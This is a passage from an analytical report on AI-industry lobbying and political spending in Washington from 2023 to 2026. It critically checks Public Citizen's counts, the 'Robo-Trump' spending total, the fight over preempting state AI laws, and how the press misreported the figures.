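The government is a customer of these companies as well as a potential regulator. Palantir received $1 billion in federal contracts in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady, and the Navy chose Anduril in early 2024 to develop AI-powered underwater vehicles. Some of their AI lobbying was presumably about Pentagon purchases rather than rules Congress might write.

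### The White House and federal agencies in 2023

Nearly all AI lobbying in 2023 involved Congress. Of the 3,410 pairs, 3,314 reported contact with the Senate and 3,283 with the House. Outside Congress, these bodies drew the most lobbyists:

| Executive body | Pairs, 2023 |
|---|---|
| White House | 1,117 |
| Commerce | 574 |
| Health and Human Services | 364 |
| Homeland Security | 364 |
| Treasury | 362 |
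| Transportation | 349 |
| Defense | 342 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 298 |

The White House count rose in every quarter of 2023, increasing 188 percent from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* (2024), the press release for the first report, gives the fourth-quarter figure as 921 but still reports a 188 percent increase, which is correct only if the figure is 931.

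Cheng and Tanglis connect the rise with President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. The order can explain some of the fourth-quarter growth and perhaps some of the earlier growth, since the White House had been working on AI policy for months. But AI lobbying more than doubled that year, so the White House count would probably have risen a good deal without the order.

### Data centers

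Lobbying on data centers surged later than AI lobbying in general. In 2023, the total number of AI lobbyists rose by two-thirds, but the number who mentioned data centers rose only from 68 to 74. That number then doubled to 153 in 2024 and reached 406 in 2025. The 497 percent rise since 2022 is partly due to the small starting number, and even in 2025 only about one AI lobbyist in nine mentioned data centers.

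The growth has continued since. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reports that more than 200 organisations lobbied on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. One lobbyist for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities told Cama that almost all of her clients were now lobbying on the subject.

Electric utilities were among the most active lobbyists on data centers, and much of the lobbying concerned who should pay for new power plants and transmission lines. Google, Oracle and Microsoft also lobbied, as did property developers, the unions whose members build the centers, and the Sierra Club. Not all of the lobbying was on behalf of the AI industry, and some groups opposed its plans, including Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium on construction.

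Another trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, launched in November 2025, led by a former senator and a former congressman. Its members include Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Duke Energy. It had not yet appeared in any lobbying disclosure when Tanglis and O'Grady finished their report.

### The $1.1 billion in *Robo-Trump*

Claypool's total for what he calls Big Tech's "influence spending" is $1.127 billion:

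| Category | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Political spending by executives and investors | $764.5 million | 2024 election cycle and 2025 to date |
| Federal lobbying by companies | $314 million | First three quarters of 2025 |
| Gifts for Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom | $48.6 million | Late 2024 and 2025 |

The arithmetic is sound. The harder question is what belongs in the total.

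Elon Musk's $351 million is 46 percent of the political spending and almost a third of the whole $1.127 billion. Jeffrey and Janine Yass are second with $116 million. Claypool includes them because Jeffrey Yass invested in ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Donors who leaned Republican gave 74 percent of the political money. Donors who leaned Democratic, such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Reid Hoffman, formerly of PayPal, gave about $103 million, and donors whom Claypool labels bipartisan or single-issue gave $94 million. Some of the 2025 money consisted of pledges that he took from news reports.

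The lobbying figure covers all issues, not only AI, and combines two OpenSecrets categories, electronics ($226 million) and internet businesses ($88 million). Meta spent the most, $19.8 million, followed by Amazon with $14 million. The top 20 spenders also include eBay and the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade group, both of which have many concerns besides AI.

Bloomberg Government's estimate for AI-related lobbying in 2025 is much lower, at almost $130 million. It counts only payments to outside firms, but it covers the full year and clients from every industry, so it isn't the AI portion of Claypool's $314 million. No published figure isolates the technology sector's spending on AI lobbying.

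Claypool's total counts political spending from the start of the 2024 election cycle but lobbying only from January 2025, so in one respect its lobbying figure is too low. Counting the two earlier years of lobbying would have added several hundred million dollars if the sector had spent at roughly the 2025 rate.

The figures for the smallest category have held up worst over time. They consist of $21.6 million for the inauguration and $27 million for the ballroom, but $22 million of the ballroom money was not an ordinary donation. It came from Google's settlement of a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube. Claypool wrote that all the largest technology companies were helping to pay for the ballroom, but he had amounts for only three donors.

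A confidential list that the Washington Post obtained in October 2026 filled in many of the others. Stanciuc's *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (2026) reports that the list shows $333 million in ballroom donations by the end of September. Nvidia had not been on the White House's public list of donors. *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, puts the technology sector's share at more than $126 million. It lists $10 million from Palantir, compared with the $2.5 million Claypool reported.

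Replacing Claypool's $27 million with $126 million would raise his total to about $1.23 billion. The two tallies may use different definitions of the sector, and some of the gifts may have come after he published, so the difference is not necessarily money he missed.

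## The case against industry influence and how the press used it

Public Citizen used its counts of lobbyists to argue that companies were shaping AI policy to serve their own interests. It made this claim more forcefully in 2026 than in 2024, but still relied mainly on those counts.

### How the claim hardened

In 2024, Cheng and Tanglis concluded that powerful corporate interests were "likely having a disproportionate influence" on how US AI laws would develop. They asked the government to be wary of corporate lobbying and to listen to people who represent the public, but they didn't propose any legislation.

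They also argued that the corporate share of lobbying understates the influence of business, because nonprofits' interests are often "deeply intertwined" with those of companies. They cited the Mayo Clinic, which signed a ten-year partnership with Google in 2019 to move onto its cloud platform. In 2023 the clinic agreed to test Google's AI tools for searching medical records and helping doctors with diagnosis. One hospital is weak evidence that such ties are common. The deal does give Mayo a stake in AI rules, but a hospital that uses another company's AI might well want those rules to be strict.

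By November 2025, Public Citizen was linking the technology sector's money to the Republican effort to override state AI laws. In *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025), the press release for *Robo-Trump*, the group's co-president Robert Weissman said the industry was getting "a massive return on investment" from President Trump. In *From Principles to Policy*, his testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, Branch (2025) said Republicans were pursuing the override "at the behest of the AI industry".

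Tanglis and O'Grady went further in February 2026, writing that the surge in AI lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They argued that Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI even though polls showed that the public overwhelmingly wanted it to. In a Gallup poll that Branch cited, 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. This gives reason to suspect lobbyists, but people who agree that there should be rules may disagree about which ones, and Tanglis and O'Grady don't follow any bill through Congress to show that lobbyists stopped it.

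Their report ends with five demands, taken from Branch's testimony. Congress should:

- reject blanket preemption and deregulatory sandboxes
- write enforceable rules for each sector
- pay for more technical expertise at the regulators
- protect workers, children and communities
- refuse to let taxpayers cover the losses on speculative AI investments

The word "blanket" matters because Public Citizen does want a federal AI law. Branch told the committee that the law should set a minimum level of protection and leave states free to go further. Although the report is about lobbying, none of its five demands would change the rules on lobbying or its disclosure.

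### What Congress had done

Tanglis and O'Grady were largely right about Congress, which had still not passed a comprehensive AI law at the end of 2026. It had passed narrower measures, notably the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress. About half of them aimed to reduce harms from the technology.

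It is harder to show that lobbyists caused the inaction. Congress also passed no comprehensive AI law between 2020 and 2022, when AI lobbying was flat and involved less than a third as many lobbyist–client pairs as in 2025. The inaction therefore began before the surge, though the comparison isn't decisive because far fewer people were asking for such a law then. Branch himself offered another explanation when he called the congressional process "polarized and paralyzed", since a Congress in that state might fail to pass an AI law even if no one lobbied against it.

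Government activity may also drive lobbying. Cheng and Tanglis attributed part of the growth in 2023 to President Biden's executive order, and they expected more as agencies carried it out and Congress considered new bills. If so, the number of lobbyists would rise as regulation became more likely, whether or not they influenced it.

Political science hasn't settled the question of industry influence. Speaking at the University of Vermont in *Behind closed doors*, Garlick (2026) linked lobbying to important policy outcomes, including higher health care costs, but said "we know little" about how interest groups influence legislation. His research starts by measuring where groups lobby, on what subjects and how they communicate. Public Citizen's counts help with the first two. To show influence, researchers would also need to know what each client asked for and whether lawmakers changed a bill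 as a result.

### Companies on opposite sides

The filings don't record what clients asked for, and AI companies disagree with one another. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, OpenAI and Google backed the 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI because they thought differing state laws would create uncertainty and hold back innovation. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country could not wait for Congress to act. Public Citizen's method puts all three companies in the corporate 82 percent, and would also put a record label there if it wanted copyright protection against AI developers.

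A company's position can also change without affecting the count. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Washington a few years earlier to support broad AI regulation. By 2025 the company was trying to avoid it.

Companies may support regulation out of self-interest. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would help its own business. Public Citizen could accept that criticism and still argue that corporations have too much say in shaping the rules, but that would be a different argument from the claim that lobbyists have prevented them.

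Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, connected the heavy spending on the midterms to political divisions within the industry. Moore reported that the super PAC Leading the Future, which got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million, while a separate super PAC funded by Anthropic planned to spend $20 million. Affiliates of Leading the Future had already opposed a congressional candidate who co-sponsored an AI safety bill in New York.

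### The fight over state AI laws

The 2025 proposal to block state AI laws is the best available test of the industry's power in Congress, because leading companies wanted this specific measure and lawmakers had to decide on it.

On 25 June 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that AI leaders had persuaded the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the party's main tax bill. It called this "a stunning demonstration of their ascendant influence", though a handful of Republicans firmly opposed the ban. Six days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

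Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, said in September that it was "not at all dead". In late 2025 Republicans tried to add similar language to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. An analyst quoted by Raw Story said the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". In a warning the day before the signing, Branch had described the two attempts in Congress and the planned order as a single strategy.

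The industry got its proposal onto the agenda and had a receptive president, but it couldn't get the ban through Congress in a year of record AI lobbying. Spending didn't decide the outcome. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Raw Story, while Anthropic, which was on the winning side in opposing the ban, had spent just over $5.1 million since 2023. The Washington Examiner gives Anthropic's lobbyists some of the credit for its legislative victories, but this rests on the same kind of inference as Public Citizen's claim, and many state officials and advocacy groups also opposed the ban.

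The defeat is consistent with Tanglis and O'Grady's argument. The industry needed Congress to pass a law to block state laws, but it can avoid federal regulation if Congress does nothing. Lobbyists could be strong enough to stop a bill in committee and still too weak to get one through the Senate. The defeat does rule out the idea, encouraged by some of Public Citizen's language, that Congress does whatever the largest group of lobbyists wants.

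### Lobbying as education

Lobbyists describe their work in milder terms. In a 2024 Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said that members of Congress "want to be educated" about AI and that educating them is "the primary thing that we do". AI lobbyists gave presentations and briefing papers to lawmakers and their staff, and portrayed themselves as a source of information on a fast-changing industry.

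But most of these lobbyists also wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States didn't need a law like the European Union's AI Act. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said they constantly argued against doing what the EU had done. "I haven't heard anyone sticking up for the EU yet," he added.

Varun Krovi, another lobbyist, explained that teaching works so well because offering to answer technical questions, without asking for a vote on a particular bill, builds trust that can be useful later. Krovi worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, so the technique isn't confined to companies.

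The most advanced AI research happens at companies, which can afford the best equipment and researchers. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads the electrical engineering and computer science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that academics were keeping up but needed more computing power. Her colleague Max Tegmark compared the academics' position to trying to explain something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. MIT had briefed lawmakers in Boston and Washington, but academics told the Associated Press that members of Congress were more willing to listen to well-known technology companies.

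Tanglis responded to the argument from expertise by telling Moore that Wall Street and Silicon Valley had once insisted that the public couldn't understand their industries and should let them regulate themselves. "That didn't work out well," he said.

The AP article is better evidence for Public Citizen's claim than the headcounts are. Lawmakers and lobbyists told the AP that the industry's campaign had succeeded, citing the lack of progress on AI legislation. Lobbyists have a commercial reason to take credit for this, but lawmakers have less reason to give it to them. The mechanism also seems plausible, since a Congress that depends on companies to explain a technology will probably come to share some of their views on regulating it. But a few trusted lobbyists could have this influence through their expertise without adding much to the headcount.

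### What the press printed

The 2024 report was covered by The Hill, by Common Dreams' *What's Scarier Than Unchecked AI?* and by Futurism. Moore wrote about the 2026 report for Sludge, and figures that closely resemble its own appeared in the New York Times on 13 May 2026, in a sentence quoted by the forum commenter Argyll. All five got at least one detail wrong:

| Outlet | What it printed | Public Citizen's figure |
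|---|---|---|
| The Hill | Clients up 120% in 2023 | 108% |
| The Hill | 3,140 lobbyists in 2023 | 3,410 pairs |
| Common Dreams | 3,400 "corporate" lobbyists | About 2,900 corporate pairs |
| Common Dreams | 81 "new hires" by the US Chamber of Commerce | 81 lobbyists, new or not |
| Futurism | 17 industries besides tech | 16 |
| Sludge | 78 data-center lobbyists in 2023 | 74 |
| New York Times, as quoted by Argyll | 11% of federal lobbyists in 2023 | 17% in 2023, 11% in 2022 |

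Readers of The Hill could have caught both of its errors. It printed the correct client totals, 272 and 566, beside the wrong percentage. It also reported a 120 percent increase, but an increase from 1,552 to 3,140 would be 102 percent. Common Dreams described every lobbyist as corporate in its headline but gave the correct share, 85 percent, in the article. It probably wrote "new hires" because Public Citizen regularly writes that clients "hired" lobbyists, even when the lobbyists were existing staff.

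Failing to explain what the lobbyist figure counted misled readers more than any of these slips. Common Dreams and Futurism both reported more than 3,400 lobbyists, but the figure counts lobbyist–client pairs, which involved 2,136 people. Futurism described them as "flooding Washington DC". Public Citizen deserves much of the blame, because its press release opened with "more than 3,400 lobbyists", and Cheng and Tanglis used the same words in their key findings. They explained the unit only later, below a chart and in the methodology.

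Moore made the same mistake in 2026. He correctly gave 3,570 as the number of lobbyists in 2025, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that the number had "skyrocketed to 6,110", which is the number of pairs. He kept Tanglis and O'Grady's warning that a keyword search misses some lobbying, and strengthened it by changing their "some entities" to "many more". He left out their reminder that the lobbyists also work on other issues, and their caution about ranking AI against broader categories such as defense, so his readers did not learn why the count might exaggerate the attention that lobbyists gave to AI.

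Futurism was more careful about what the figures meant. It pointed out that the 425 lobbyists for advocacy groups could be for or against AI, and that the $957 million spent by organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 covered other subjects too. But it also said Public Citizen had found an immediate rise in lobbying after Biden's executive order. Cheng and Tanglis wrote that the order led to more lobbying, but their figures are quarterly and the order came a month into the last quarter, so they can't show an immediate rise. Lobbying of the White House had also been growing all year.

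In the sentence Argyll quotes, the Times reported that a quarter of federal lobbyists were involved in AI, "up from 11 percent in 2023", without crediting Public Citizen. The figures almost certainly come from Tanglis and O'Grady, since both percentages match theirs and only the year differs, and Argyll follows the quotation with a passage from their methodology. The wrong year may come from their phrase "the last three years", which means 2022 to 2025 in their report, but which someone writing in 2026 would count back only to 2023.

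Argyll found it hard to believe that 11 percent of lobbyists were working on AI in the year GPT-4 came out. The correct figure for that year was 17 percent, which Argyll would presumably have found even harder to believe. The correction therefore strengthens Argyll's objection to keyword counting. It also weakens the Times' account of the growth, since the share rose from 17 percent to 26 percent over those two years.

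### Later use by Public Citizen and other groups

*Robo-Trump* seems to have attracted little or no independent press coverage. Public Citizen itself made the most prominent use of it, when Branch cited it to the House committee 19 days after it came out. He told the committee that large technology companies had spent more than $764.5 million on politics, with over 75 percent going to Republican candidates. Claypool had attributed that money to executives and investors, and put the share from Republican-leaning donors at 74 percent. The change from individuals to companies matters more than the small difference in percentages, because Elon Musk alone gave 46 percent of the total.

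Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* handled the 2024 headcount better than most of the press. It cited 3,410 "lobbyist engagements" on AI in 2023, which makes clear that the figure isn't a number of people, and correctly gave the growth rate as 120 percent. But it used the figure as evidence that AI lobbying had "exploded", without adding that Public Citizen's count includes groups that wanted more regulation.

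By the autumn of 2026, other watchdogs were making much the same case from spending figures. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a small group of companies and investors is drowning out the public, mainly by funding election campaigns. The center, which works on election law, counted more than $180 million given before the midterms to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. It calls for fuller disclosure, stronger rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows companies and billionaires to spend without limit.

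POGO also used the lobbying disclosures, but counted dollars instead of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. These totals cover all of the three companies' federal lobbying, not only lobbying on AI. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".
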